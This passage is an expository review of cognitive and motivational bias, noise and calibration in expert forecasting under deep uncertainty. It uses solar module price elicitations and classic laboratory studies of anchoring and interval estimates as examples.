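# Cognitive bias in expert judgement under deep uncertainty, and how far laboratory findings carry over to real forecasting

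## What deep uncertainty is and how a biased judgement is recognised

In policy and business, expert judgement means using specialists' beliefs as evidence about a quantity that nobody has measured or can measure yet. Governments and companies use it to assess new technologies, rare hazards and untested products. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for getting experts to state their beliefs about unknown quantities, usually as probabilities or ranges. Since the 1970s psychologists have documented systematic errors in judgements like these, mostly by giving individuals short artificial tasks. Professional forecasters, by contrast, know their field, often work in groups, and may have to answer for the result. Testing whether the laboratory errors persist in professional forecasting, and how large they are, requires a way to tell a biased judgement from an unlucky one.

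Solar power is a typical case. For *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies* (2008), Curtright, Morgan and Keith asked 18 specialists between April and September 2007 what solar modules would cost in 2030 and 2050. A single module then sold for more than $4.50 per watt of peak output, and bulk buyers paid around $3.50. The researchers asked how likely the price was to fall to $0.30, roughly the level at which solar could compete as a bulk source of low-carbon power. Early respondents called that figure "way too low", so the researchers added a threshold of $1.20. Every expert put the chance of reaching $1.20 by 2030 at 70% or more, and most were certain of it. They disagreed about $0.30, which seven of the 18 thought more likely than not by 2030.

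Although solar modules had a price history, the survey asked experts because the usual way of extending that history had predicted badly over the preceding decade. Analysts usually use an experience curve, which ties price to the total capacity built so far. Capacity had grown almost tenfold, but prices had not fallen as expected. Either a temporary silicon shortage or slower learning in a maturing industry could explain this, and analysts could not tell which from the price data. *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions* (Verdolini, Diaz Anadon and colleagues, 2015) pooled this survey with four others from 2007 to 2011, covering 65 experts in all. It gave the same rationale for asking experts, which was that the future may differ from the past and experts may know things that no dataset holds. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support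 of decision making*, is stricter and would elicit judgements only where the best available research still leaves too little knowledge for a timely decision.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

The economist Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished probabilities by where they come from. Anyone can calculate the chance of rolling a six from the symmetry of the die, but insurers have to work out the chance that a building will burn by counting fires among similar buildings. Knight used the term "estimates" for judgements about situations so unusual that there are too few similar cases to count. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge the works, for example, forms a view of the likely result and of how far to trust that view. Knight thought the manufacturer's action depended as much on this confidence as on the forecast.

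Knight called measurable uncertainty "risk" and used "uncertainty" only for the kind that cannot be measured. He allowed for every gradation between the two, because no two cases, such as two buildings, are identical, and hardly any decision lacks all basis of comparison.

The modern term "deep uncertainty" comes from policy analysis. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the models that link driving forces to outcomes, the probability distributions for the main quantities in those models, or the value to place on the outcomes. The value placed on outcomes depends on what people want, so it does not affect whether a forecast was accurate. Their warning that factors that are hard to imagine today may dominate the long run matters more for forecasting. In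 forecasting, deep uncertainty therefore means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or even the list of possible outcomes.

The solar question fits the definition of deep uncertainty because the experts had no agreed model of how prices would move, and their probabilities for the $0.30 threshold diverged widely. For crystalline silicon, the most mature technology, the plausible prices they gave for 2030 ran from $0.20 to $2.60 per watt across experts and policy scenarios. An insurer who misjudges fire risk can use claims records to correct the premium, but the solar experts had no equivalent record for correcting their beliefs about 2030.

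Some analysts take this as a reason to stop predicting. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that methods built on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions under these conditions, and the 2003 book recommends strategies that perform reasonably well across many plausible futures. Such strategies depend less on any single probability, but somebody still has to judge which futures are plausible enough to include, and that person can be biased too.

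### Cognitive bias, motivational bias and noise

A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgement that comes from how people process information and leans in a predictable direction. A motivational bias is a systematic distortion that comes from what the judge wants or is rewarded for. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, give the example of a contractor who underestimates costs to make a bid more competitive, and add that motivational bias need not be deliberate. Estimates of how long a software project will take tend to be too optimistic even when nobody gains from misstating them.

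As the last example shows, cognitive and motivational biases are hard to tell apart from outside, because a low estimate can come from wishful thinking or from a failure to think of everything that might go wrong. The remedies differ, though. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt consider some cognitive biases easy to correct, by explaining the logic or splitting a question into simpler ones, but class every motivational bias as hard to correct.

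Curtright and colleagues looked for motivational bias in their panel of solar experts. They sorted the answers by how expert each respondent claimed to be in each technology, presumably because they expected specialists to favour their own, and found no clear trend. This check is fairly weak because everyone on the panel had a professional connection to solar power, and comparing them with one another would not reveal a hope they all shared for the field.

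Noise is unwanted scatter in judgements that has no consistent direction. Suppose a project will cost 100. Panel A's three experts estimate 70, 80 and 90, and panel B's estimate 60, 100 and 140. Panel A has a bias of −20, which averaging does not remove. Panel B has a lot of noise and no bias. Two of its experts miss by 40, though the panel's average is exactly right. A manager who consults one expert should prefer panel A because its typical error is smaller, but a manager who can average all three should prefer panel B.

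However, disagreement among experts is not always noise. Two people with different evidence or different defensible models should give different answers, and deep uncertainty usually allows several defensible models. To isolate noise, a researcher has to hold the information fixed, for instance by showing the same person the same case twice.

### Testing judgements against each other

A researcher can use a coherence test to check whether someone's probabilities obey the rules of probability, or a correspondence test to compare them with what happened.

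The coherence test can be applied without knowing the truth. Two events together can never be more probable than either of them alone, and people who rank them otherwise commit the conjunction fallacy. The solar questions carry similar constraints. Reaching a price of $0.30 by 2030 cannot be more probable than reaching $1.20 by 2030 or reaching $0.30 by 2050. When Curtright and colleagues found inconsistencies, they gave the experts the option to revise. Some answers only appear contradictory. For any single technology, at most two of the 18 experts gave better than even odds of reaching $0.30 by 2030, whereas seven gave such odds that at least one technology would. These judgements are compatible because, even if each technology is unlikely to reach that price, there can be a good chance that at least one will.

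Random assignment extends the idea from one person to groups. The statistician O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, asked people on a training course to spread their probability over ranges for the number of medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. One version of the form had a bottom range of "less than 60", and the other split that range into "between 50 and 59" and "less than 50". People gave fewer than 60 medals a probability of 7.7% on average when it was a single range and 10.4% in total when it was split. The sample was small, and O'Hagan regards the result only as supportive. But if a difference between randomly formed groups is larger than chance would produce, it reveals an effect of wording, regardless of how many medals China wins.

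It does not show which group was closer to the truth. Coherent judgements can also be wrong. An expert who in 2007 gave $1.20 modules a 1% chance of arriving and a 99% chance of not arriving would have broken no rule of probability.

### Why deep uncertainty weakens the test against outcomes

Decision makers care mainly about correspondence, but it is hard to check. Knight saw that we can find out how reliable estimates are only by tabulating many of them, and that the decisions that most need an estimate have too few similar cases to tabulate.

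Outcomes also come late. The solar experts forecast prices 23 and 43 years ahead, which is far too long for anyone to learn from the result or choose better experts in the meantime. Outcomes are few as well, because eighteen people forecast the same price and all their judgements can be checked only against the one path it takes. Curtright and colleagues also had 14 of the experts estimate prices under four policy scenarios. At most one of those scenarios can come about, so the estimates for the others can never be checked.

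Interim checks help somewhat in recognising bias. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, found that both experts and models had underestimated progress by 2019 in almost all the energy technologies they examined. But errors in the same direction may share a cause, in which case they are much weaker evidence of bias than the same number of independent errors.

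An outcome must also measure the quantity that the experts forecast. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) puts the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants at $44 per megawatt-hour. That figure cannot settle a question about module cost per watt, because the cost of electricity also depends on sunshine, financing and the rest of the plant. A more useful figure, from pv magazine, is the average cost of complete large solar systems in 2024, which was $691 per kilowatt, or about $0.69 per watt. The modules must have cost less than that, so their cost fell below the $1.20 threshold well before 2030, but the figure does not show whether it fell below $0.30.

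Researchers can partly solve this problem with seed questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers that are known or soon will be. This lets researchers score the experts now, but only by assuming that skill on the seed questions carries over to the question that matters.

### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

When outcomes are known, the basic measure is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 90% probability, about nine in ten of them occur. The kind of overconfidence that matters most for elicitation is stating probabilities that are too extreme, or ranges that are too narrow, for what one knows.

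Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. A useful forecaster also needs resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to events that turn out differently.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, reflects both. Take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, square the difference, and average over all forecasts. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The squaring has a purpose. If a person believes the chance is *p* but states *q*, the expected score is

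*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

This is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so anyone trying to get a good score does best by reporting their real belief.

Now take ten forecasts at 90%, of which seven come true. Each of the seven hits costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the three misses costs (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 2.50 and the average 0.25, no better than saying 50% throughout. Had the forecaster said 70% every time, the hits would have cost 0.09 each and the misses 0.49 each, for an average of 0.21. The gap of 0.04 is the squared distance between 90% and 70%, and is the penalty for poor calibration. To get below 0.21 on these ten events, a forecaster needs resolution:

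| Forecasts for the same ten events, seven of which happen | Calibration penalty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 100% for five events that all happen, 40% for five of which two happen | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

In each row, the score is 0.21 plus the calibration penalty minus the resolution. The 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3) depends only on the events, so Brier scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable, and a forecaster can appear skilled by answering easy questions.

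Seven out of ten does not quite show that the forecaster was overconfident. A perfectly calibrated person whose 90% forecasts are independent will see seven or fewer out of ten come true about 7% of the time. The chance of seeing 70 or fewer out of 100 come true is less than one in ten million. Under deep uncertainty, the number of forecasts on record is usually closer to ten than to a hundred, and often it is one. The solar experts who were certain of $1.20 have a perfect score of 0 on that question, and a colleague who said 70% would have 0.09, but this difference does not show that certainty was more reasonable in 2007.

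For quantities such as costs and dates, experts usually give a credible interval, a range that they believe contains the true value with a stated probability, such as 90%. The hit rate is the share of an expert's intervals that contain the true value. O'Hagan notes that in some studies 95% intervals have contained as few as 65% of the true values. He cautions that researchers who pick questions from almanacs may favour those with surprising answers, in which case a low hit rate partly reflects the choice of questions. A good hit rate can also mislead, since an expert who gives nine ranges that are far too wide and one that is far too narrow may score exactly 90%.

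Analysts sometimes adjust for an expected bias when they interpret experts' answers. Curtright and colleagues asked experts for the "absolute highest" and "absolute lowest" prices, but treated the ranges as roughly 95% intervals, citing the tendency to overconfidence and comments from several of the experts. They had no hit rate for these particular experts on which to base the adjustment, though it may well have been sensible.

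### What a study of expert bias has to supply

A study of bias in experts needs a standard of correctness, a sample of experts and a task. The standard may be a rule of probability, a known answer, a later outcome or a randomly formed comparison group. Each standard detects different errors, and a study that tests only whether judgements are coherent, meaning consistent with the rules of probability, cannot show whether they are accurate.

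The sample raises the question of who counts as an expert, and in which subject. Curtright and colleagues drew their 18 respondents from a pool of 58, and people who take part in a long survey may differ from those who do not. Many of the 18 were also unfamiliar with the capacity factor, the ratio of a plant's average output to its peak output, which is needed to compare power sources. They knew solar devices very well but power systems less well, and forecasting commercial success requires knowledge of both.

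Engineers do not ordinarily form or use their expectations by filling in probabilities in a workbook. At work they can consult colleagues, look things up and change their minds, and they may also have a budget to defend. External validity is the extent to which a study's result holds for other people, tasks and settings, and it tends to be lower when the standard for scoring judgements is better. Researchers get the cleanest standards from short questions with known answers, which resemble working forecasts least. Real projects provide the right people and the right task, but often leave no written probability to score.

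## Theories of why experts err when data are scarce

Theories of biased judgement have different implications for professional forecasters. The most influential is the heuristics-and-biases account. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, argued that people seldom calculate probabilities and instead rely on heuristics, shortcuts that replace a hard judgement with an easier one. They compared this with how people judge distance partly by how sharply they see an object, which usually works but makes things look too far away in poor visibility. Heuristics for probability are also generally useful, but they lead to errors in predictable directions.

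### Representativeness, availability and anchoring

Representativeness means judging how likely something is to belong to a class by how closely it resembles a typical member. People who judge this way neglect the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in the whole class of similar cases, because resemblance does not depend on it. In one experiment, people read short personality sketches of individuals supposedly picked at random from 100 professionals. The researchers told one group that the 100 were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. For any sketch, the odds that it described an engineer should have been (0.7/0.3)² = 5.44 times as high in the first group, but the two groups gave essentially the same answers. People used the base rates correctly when they had no sketch, but when they were given a deliberately uninformative one, both groups put the chance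 that it described an engineer at 50%.

People who judge by resemblance also ignore how well the evidence predicts the outcome. In another study, participants read an account of a student teacher's practice lesson. Some rated the lesson, while others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. The two sets of scores were identical, although a single lesson is a poor guide to a career. A forecaster with weak evidence should stay close to the average for similar cases, and one with worthless evidence should give the same forecast every time.

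Availability means judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When researchers asked people how many different committees they could form from a group of ten, the median answer was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. The correct answer is 45 for both, and the numbers are equal because each choice of two members leaves out a different group of eight. People gave higher estimates for the small committees because those are easier to picture. For the same reason, people may badly underestimate a project's risk if its dangers are hard to imagine. This matters especially under deep uncertainty, where nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong.

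Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to shift towards a number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from that number and adjust too little. They gave high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight, which is 40,320. The median estimate was 512 when the sequence began with 1 and 2,250 when it began with 8, presumably because students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated.

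The chance of success at a single step of a plan can also act as an anchor. If a new product has to pass seven independent stages, each with a 90% chance of success, it has only a 48% chance of passing them all. People who start from 90% and adjust too little will be too optimistic. People will also underestimate the chance of a breakdown if they adjust too little from the small chance that a single component will fail. A reactor with many components may well fail somewhere even if each component is reliable.

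Anchoring could also explain why experts' credible intervals are too narrow, if they start from a best guess and do not move far enough in either direction. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to name values for 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Beijing, that they thought the truth had only a 10% chance of lying beyond. The truth lay beyond them 24% of the time, so this group was overconfident. A second group saw those values and judged the odds directly, so they did not have to start from a best guess. If the form of the question had made no difference, they would have answered 9 to 1, but their median answer was 3 to 1. This group was too cautious, as events to which it gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time.

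A later explanation of anchoring is that the anchor affects which examples people recall. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) illustrates this with the average price of a German car. People who first consider whether it is above or below $100,000 think of Mercedes and Audis, while people who start from $30,000 think of Volkswagens, so they average different samples of cars. If this explanation is right, experts should resist anchors better when they can recall the relevant facts directly, which they can rarely do for a technology that does not yet exist.

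Tversky and Kahneman did not attribute these errors to wishful thinking, and several persisted when researchers paid people for correct answers. Tversky and Kahneman also doubted that experience alone would remove the errors. To discover that only half of their 90% forecasts come true, people would have to group their forecasts by stated probability and count how many came true, and hardly anyone does this unprompted.

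### Case-based judgement

In both base-rate neglect and insensitivity to weak evidence, people give too much weight to the details of one case and too little to what is known about similar cases. Psychologists call this case-based judgement. Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, used this idea to predict what errors experts at a Canadian programme for inventors would make.

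Suppose that reviewers give a favourable report to 60% of the products that eventually succeed and 20% of those that eventually fail. A favourable report is then three times as likely for a success as for a failure, and an unfavourable one is half as likely. A purely case-based judge turns these ratios straight into probabilities of 75% and 33%. The correct probabilities also depend on how often products in the field succeed:

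| Share of all products that succeed | Report | Correct probability of success | Case-based judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Favourable | 25% | 75% |
| 10% | Unfavourable | 5% | 33% |
| 90% | Favourable | 96% | 75% |
| 90% | Unfavourable | 82% | 33% |

The judge overpredicts success in fields where it is rare and underpredicts it in fields where it is common. In both, the judge still ranks products with favourable reports above the rest, so a person can be good at choosing between products but bad at estimating their chances of success.

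Random support theory turns this idea into a model of calibration. It assumes that judges weigh the support, or perceived evidence, for an outcome against the support for its alternative, and state the outcome's share of the total as its probability. If success has three times as much support as failure, the judge says 75%. Support varies randomly from case to case, and the model has four parameters. The base rate and discriminability describe the environment. Discriminability is how much more support the evidence tends to give to the correct answer than to the wrong one. Focal bias and extremity describe the judge. Focal bias is the extra support that the judge gives to the outcome in question whether or not it is true. Extremity is how widely support varies across cases, and more variation pushes the stated probabilities closer to 0% and 100%.

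Each environment has one combination of focal bias and extremity that gives perfect calibration, with focal bias matched to the base rate and extremity matched to the strength of the evidence. In the case-based version of the theory, judges adjust neither enough, so their forecasts are too extreme when the evidence is weak and not extreme enough when it is strong. In this theory, overconfidence is therefore not a fixed human trait.

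Åstebro and Koehler report that Koehler, Brenner and Griffin documented this pattern in experts' judgements at work, and that Brenner, Griffin and Koehler later reproduced it in the laboratory by varying features of the environment. The laboratory work matters because a model with two adjustable parameters for the judge can fit many calibration curves after the fact, so predicting how the curve changes with the base rate is a harder test of the model.

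Åstebro and Koehler propose keeping the experts' ranking but tying each rank to a probability that takes the whole class into account. This requires a class of past cases. For a new type of solar cell, people can reasonably disagree over whether the class is earlier solar cells, all energy technologies or all laboratory prototypes, and each would give a different base rate.

### Unrepresentative questions and simple rules

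Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attribute the errors to the questions people are asked. In their theory, a person who has to say which of two German cities is larger first tries to recall the populations. If that fails, the person tries cues, starting with the most reliable, and uses the first one that distinguishes the two cities. One cue was whether a city had a football team in the top national league. Among pairs of large West German cities in which only one had a team, that city was the larger 91% of the time. Someone who has learned this from experience will be about 91% confident and well calibrated, despite using only one cue.

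The method fails when question writers favour cases in which good cues mislead. For example, whether New York or Rome is farther north is an attractive quiz question because almost everyone gets it wrong. The researchers tested 80 students on 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and on all 300 pairs from a random sample of 25 cities. On the general-knowledge questions, average confidence was 66.7% but only 52.9% of answers were correct. Across all the city questions, overconfidence disappeared, as the theory predicted. When students said they were certain, they were right 72.4% of the time on general knowledge and 90.8% on the cities.

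The students also estimated how many of each 50 questions they had answered correctly. On general knowledge, these estimates were off by only about one question, even though the students were far too confident in single answers. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argued that most such "errors" do not violate probability theory, partly because a probability for a single case differs from a frequency. This defence is of little help to a manager who has to act on single-case probabilities. But the students' estimates suggest asking experts how many of their forecasts they expect to come true, as well as how sure they are of each.

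Griffin and Tversky objected that the city questions were easier. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so a difference in difficulty could produce the same result. Juslin, Winman and Olsson replied in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000) with a review of 95 sets of results from selected questions and 35 from randomly sampled ones. Average confidence was 73% for both kinds. Accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the sampled ones, so overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point respectively. Among hard sets matched for accuracy, overconfidence was 10 points for selected questions and 5 for sampled ones.

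The selection of questions therefore matters, but it does not explain all the overconfidence on hard questions. Harvey (1997) had also concluded that some overconfidence remains when researchers sample questions properly. The review by Juslin and colleagues left out topics in which participants had extensive professional experience and covered only choices between two answers. It is good evidence against inferring a general human failing from quiz results, but it does not show whether engineers' cost ranges are wide enough.

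Other research supports the view that simple rules work well in some environments. Åstebro and Koehler cite a finding by Dawes that adding up cues with equal weights is often as accurate as using statistically fitted weights, apparently because cues overlap so much that the exact weights hardly matter. They also describe a study by Zacharakis and Meyer of 51 venture capitalists, in which an equal-weight rule classified 60% of early-stage projects correctly, while the investors averaged between 17.1% and 39.5%. But somebody still has to choose the cues and know whether each one counts for or against an outcome, and experts often disagree about this under deep uncertainty.

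### Overconfidence from random error

Noise alone can make an unbiased judge look overconfident, as Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*. Suppose that every event in a set has a true chance of 70% and that a judge believes exactly this. However, the judge is imprecise in turning beliefs into numbers, and reports 50% or 90% at random. Over 200 forecasts, the expected results are:

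| Reported probability | Forecasts | Events that happen | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 20 points too high |
| 50% | 100 | 70 | 20 points too low |
| Average of 70% | 200 | 140 | None |

A researcher would diagnose overconfidence from the 90% forecasts alone, but underconfidence from the 50% forecasts alone. Erev and colleagues found the same ambiguity in real data when they reanalysed three studies. They got either result from the same judgements, depending on whether they sorted the judgements by stated or objective probability.

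The noise in the example still raises the judge's Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25, but averaging many of the judge's reports would remove it.

Near the ends of the probability scale, noise can also shift the average judgement. Suppose the true chance is 5% and a judge errs by 20 points, equally often in either direction. Since no one can report less than 0%, the reports are 25% and 0%, which average 12.5%. Noisy judges would therefore overpredict success in a field where it is rare, even if they knew the base rate. Overprediction supports the case-based account only to the extent that it exceeds what noise would produce.

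Judgements do contain substantial noise. Juslin and colleagues fitted an error model to almost 40,000 responses from their laboratory and estimated a typical error of about 14 percentage points in reporting a probability. Professionals are inconsistent too. In a study by Goldberg that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians used personality-test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements, and on new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians themselves. Such a model reproduces a clinician's systematic errors but applies the same rule every time, so its advantage must come from removing noise.

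Researchers still dispute how much of the overconfidence reported in the literature is noise. Harvey objected that those who explain it as a statistical artefact seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something different from what psychologists had set out to explain. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, concluded from the research that random error can account for much, but not all, of the miscalibration.

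### When experience produces skill

Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating flaws in intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure. The commanders usually considered a single option, which they recognised from experience, and imagined carrying it out before acting. Kahneman and Klein agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. They also agreed that it develops only when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and people have enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them.

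Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Infection has real early signs, and the nurses see many sick infants and soon learn from blood tests whether they were right. Someone picking stocks from public information does not meet the first condition, because the price should already reflect any valid cue.

In a 1992 review, the psychologist James Shanteau compared professions by the quality of their judgements. Livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts did well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did badly. Task features that favoured good performance included predictable outcomes, plenty of experience, good feedback and material that stays the same while the expert examines it. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be expert at checking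 accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. A professional title is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular judgement is skilled, and so is the expert's own confidence, because correct and incorrect intuitions feel the same.

Feedback can also mislead. Wright and colleagues repeat the example of a busy waiter who guesses which customers will tip badly and serves them poorly. They leave small tips, which he takes as confirmation. A company that funds only the projects its experts favour has a similar problem, because it never learns how the rejected ones would have done and its money helps the chosen ones succeed. Even plentiful, clean feedback is not enough if people ignore it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but in one study they were no better calibrated than lay people about how often certain hands occur. Weather forecasters, who make frequent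 forecasts, learn the results quickly and hear complaints from users, do much better.

Forecasting under deep uncertainty meets neither condition. Experts who cannot agree on a model cannot be sure which cues are valid, and a cue that used to work may stop working, as cumulative capacity did for solar prices in the years before 2007. Feedback also arrives too late and too rarely for them to learn from it. Experts may still be skilled at parts of the problem, such as judging whether a laboratory device will survive manufacture.

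Wright and colleagues think that when experts cannot learn from outcomes, an analyst can only make sure the experts' probabilities are coherent. This is a weak safeguard, because in the researchers' own earlier studies, people with more coherent probabilities were no better calibrated, and calculating complex probabilities from simpler ones did not improve calibration either.

### What the theories predict about forecasting at work

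Laboratory research may have made people's judgement look worse than it is by removing the chance to learn. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, analysed 604 experiments to explain a sudden change in how researchers saw human judgement. A 1967 review of more than 160 experiments had found people to be fairly good intuitive statisticians, but seven years later Tversky and Kahneman concluded nearly the opposite. Lejarraga and Hertwig found that later researchers mostly gave people written scenarios, whereas earlier researchers had often let them learn from a series of events. They infer that this change contributed to the more negative view.

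If they are right, the errors should shrink in jobs that provide regular feedback, such as nursing, and a written problem with no feedback is a poor model of that work. But this gives little reason to expect smaller errors in forecasts of new technologies. Forecasting solar prices in 2050 also lacks regular feedback, so in this one respect the written problem is a fairly good model of it.

If the heuristics-and-biases account is right, experts should make the same errors at work as in the laboratory whenever they rely on intuition. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people with statistical training avoid elementary mistakes but make similar ones in more intricate problems. The account also implies that raising the stakes should reduce errors less than replacing intuition with explicit calculation.

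If the case-based account is right, experts can err in either direction. We would expect engineers to overestimate the chances of inventions, which usually fail, and underestimate those of routine upgrades, which usually succeed. If they overestimated both, another cause, such as hope or pressure to win funding, would be more likely.

Gigerenzer and colleagues predict that experts will be well calibrated on a random sample of questions from a stable field they know, but overconfident when the questions are selected for difficulty or the field has changed. Both conditions are common under deep uncertainty, since clients rarely pay for an elicitation on a question that the usual cues can settle. So although the theory defends human judgement in general, it gives little reason to trust expert judgement in these cases.

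Judges become less consistent when there are many cues and the outcome is hard to predict, so random error should grow at work under those conditions. Individual experts would then look more overconfident than students answering quiz questions. Averaging an expert's repeated judgements of the same case should remove much of the excess, provided the expert judges the case afresh each time rather than remembering the last answer. If the average is still too extreme, something other than noise is the cause.

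## Laboratory experiments on anchoring and interval estimates

Much of the evidence on how people make numerical estimates comes from two laboratory designs. In an anchoring experiment, researchers randomly give people a high number, a low number or no number, and then ask everyone the same question. In an interval experiment, people state ranges for many quantities, and researchers who know the answers count how many ranges contain the true value.

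In the best-known anchoring experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Researchers often express the size of such an effect as an anchoring index:

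anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

This design, like O'Hagan's test with Olympic medals, does not require knowing the right answer, so researchers can use it for questions under deep uncertainty. In the textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*, Plous describes surveying more than 2,000 people between 1985 and 1987 about the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. People he first asked whether the chance was above or below 1% gave lower probabilities than people who saw no number, and those he first asked about 90% or 99% gave higher ones. Familiarity with nuclear issues and concern about war did not seem to change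 the effect.

Interval experiments measure overconfidence directly, though they require questions with known answers. Participants usually give two limits for each quantity: a value they think the truth has only a 1% chance of falling below, and another they think it has only a 1% chance of exceeding. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) call the share of true values that fall outside these limits the "surprise index". A well-calibrated person would have a surprise index of 2%, or a hit rate of 98%.

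### Surprise rates before and after feedback

Alpert and Raiffa ran the classic interval experiments in 1969 and later published them as *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*. Their participants were students on Harvard Business School courses who already knew the basics of decision analysis. In one group, 46% of the true values fell outside the 98% ranges. In another, 40% fell outside the 99.8% ranges. When the researchers asked for the "minimum possible" and "maximum possible" values, 47% still fell outside. The students seem to have given much the same range whatever level of certainty the question specified.

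Alpert and Raiffa then had three more groups estimate ten quantities, gave them a detailed report on their results, and urged them to spread their extreme values further apart. On ten new quantities, surprises fell from 39% to 23% in two of the groups and from 21% to 9% in the third. Even the best group had more than four times as many surprises as it should have had.

Longer training helped too, though not always by much. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that surprises fell from 39% to 12% over four sessions in a study by Schaefer and Borcherding, and from 32% to 20% over five rounds in one by Pickhardt and Wallace. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1978) found that almost all the improvement came from the first round of feedback and that it carried over only partly to other tasks. One scored practice round before an elicitation therefore seems worthwhile, but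 it would be risky to assume that the experts are well calibrated afterwards.

O'Hagan warned that almanac questions can be obscure or tricky, which could explain some of these surprises. That explanation does not fit an experiment by Brown, which Lichtenstein and colleagues also describe. Brown gave 31 people extensive historical data with each of 14 questions. When he asked for the consumer price index in December 1970, for example, they could see its quarterly values since March 1962. Even so, 42% of the true values fell outside their 98% ranges. On 11 of the questions, copying the historical minimum and maximum would have produced no surprises.

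People also widen their ranges too little as they look further ahead. Pickhardt and Wallace had 32 graduate students play a production-scheduling game and forecast events one, two or three simulated days ahead. The share of outcomes that fell outside their ranges rose from 7% to 24% and then 32%. A three-day forecast in a game is very different from a 23-year forecast for the solar industry, but if the pattern holds over longer periods, an expert's hit rate on short-term seed questions will overstate the reliability of their long-term ranges.

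### How the form of the question changes the range

An 80% range with equal tails leaves a 10% chance on each side. People should therefore give the same two endpoints whether they are asked for the range or asked separately for a value the truth is 90% likely to exceed and a value it is 90% likely to fall below. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), Soll and Klayman found in 2004 that people were more overconfident when they gave a single range, possibly because separate questions make people think about why the value might be low and then why it might be high, which brings more evidence to mind.

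In an older study reviewed by Lichtenstein and colleagues, Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards compared the same two formats as Tversky and Kahneman and found an even larger effect. The surprise rate was 34% when people named values for given probabilities, but only 5% when they judged the probabilities of given values, such as the chance that Canada's population in 1973 exceeded 25 million. Each group had only seven to nine people. The values in the questions may also have helped the second group, since a researcher who knows the answer can hardly avoid choosing values that hint at a sensible range. In an elicitation under deep uncertainty, the analyst does not know the answer and could choose values that mislead.

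These results are consistent with Tversky and Kahneman's idea that people anchor on a best guess, but direct tests have given conflicting results. If the idea is right, asking for a best guess first should make ranges narrower. Bruza, Welsh and colleagues note that Heywood-Smith, Welsh and Begg observed this in 2008, whereas Block and Harper had reported wider ranges in 1991. The form of the question clearly affects how wide the range is, but the reason is still uncertain.

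Noise is another possible explanation, because people whose ranges vary more in width will miss the true value more often, even if the average width is the same. Soll and Klayman tested this and concluded that noise accounts for only part of the overconfidence. The ranges were also too narrow on average, in some cases only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

### What specialist knowledge adds to a range

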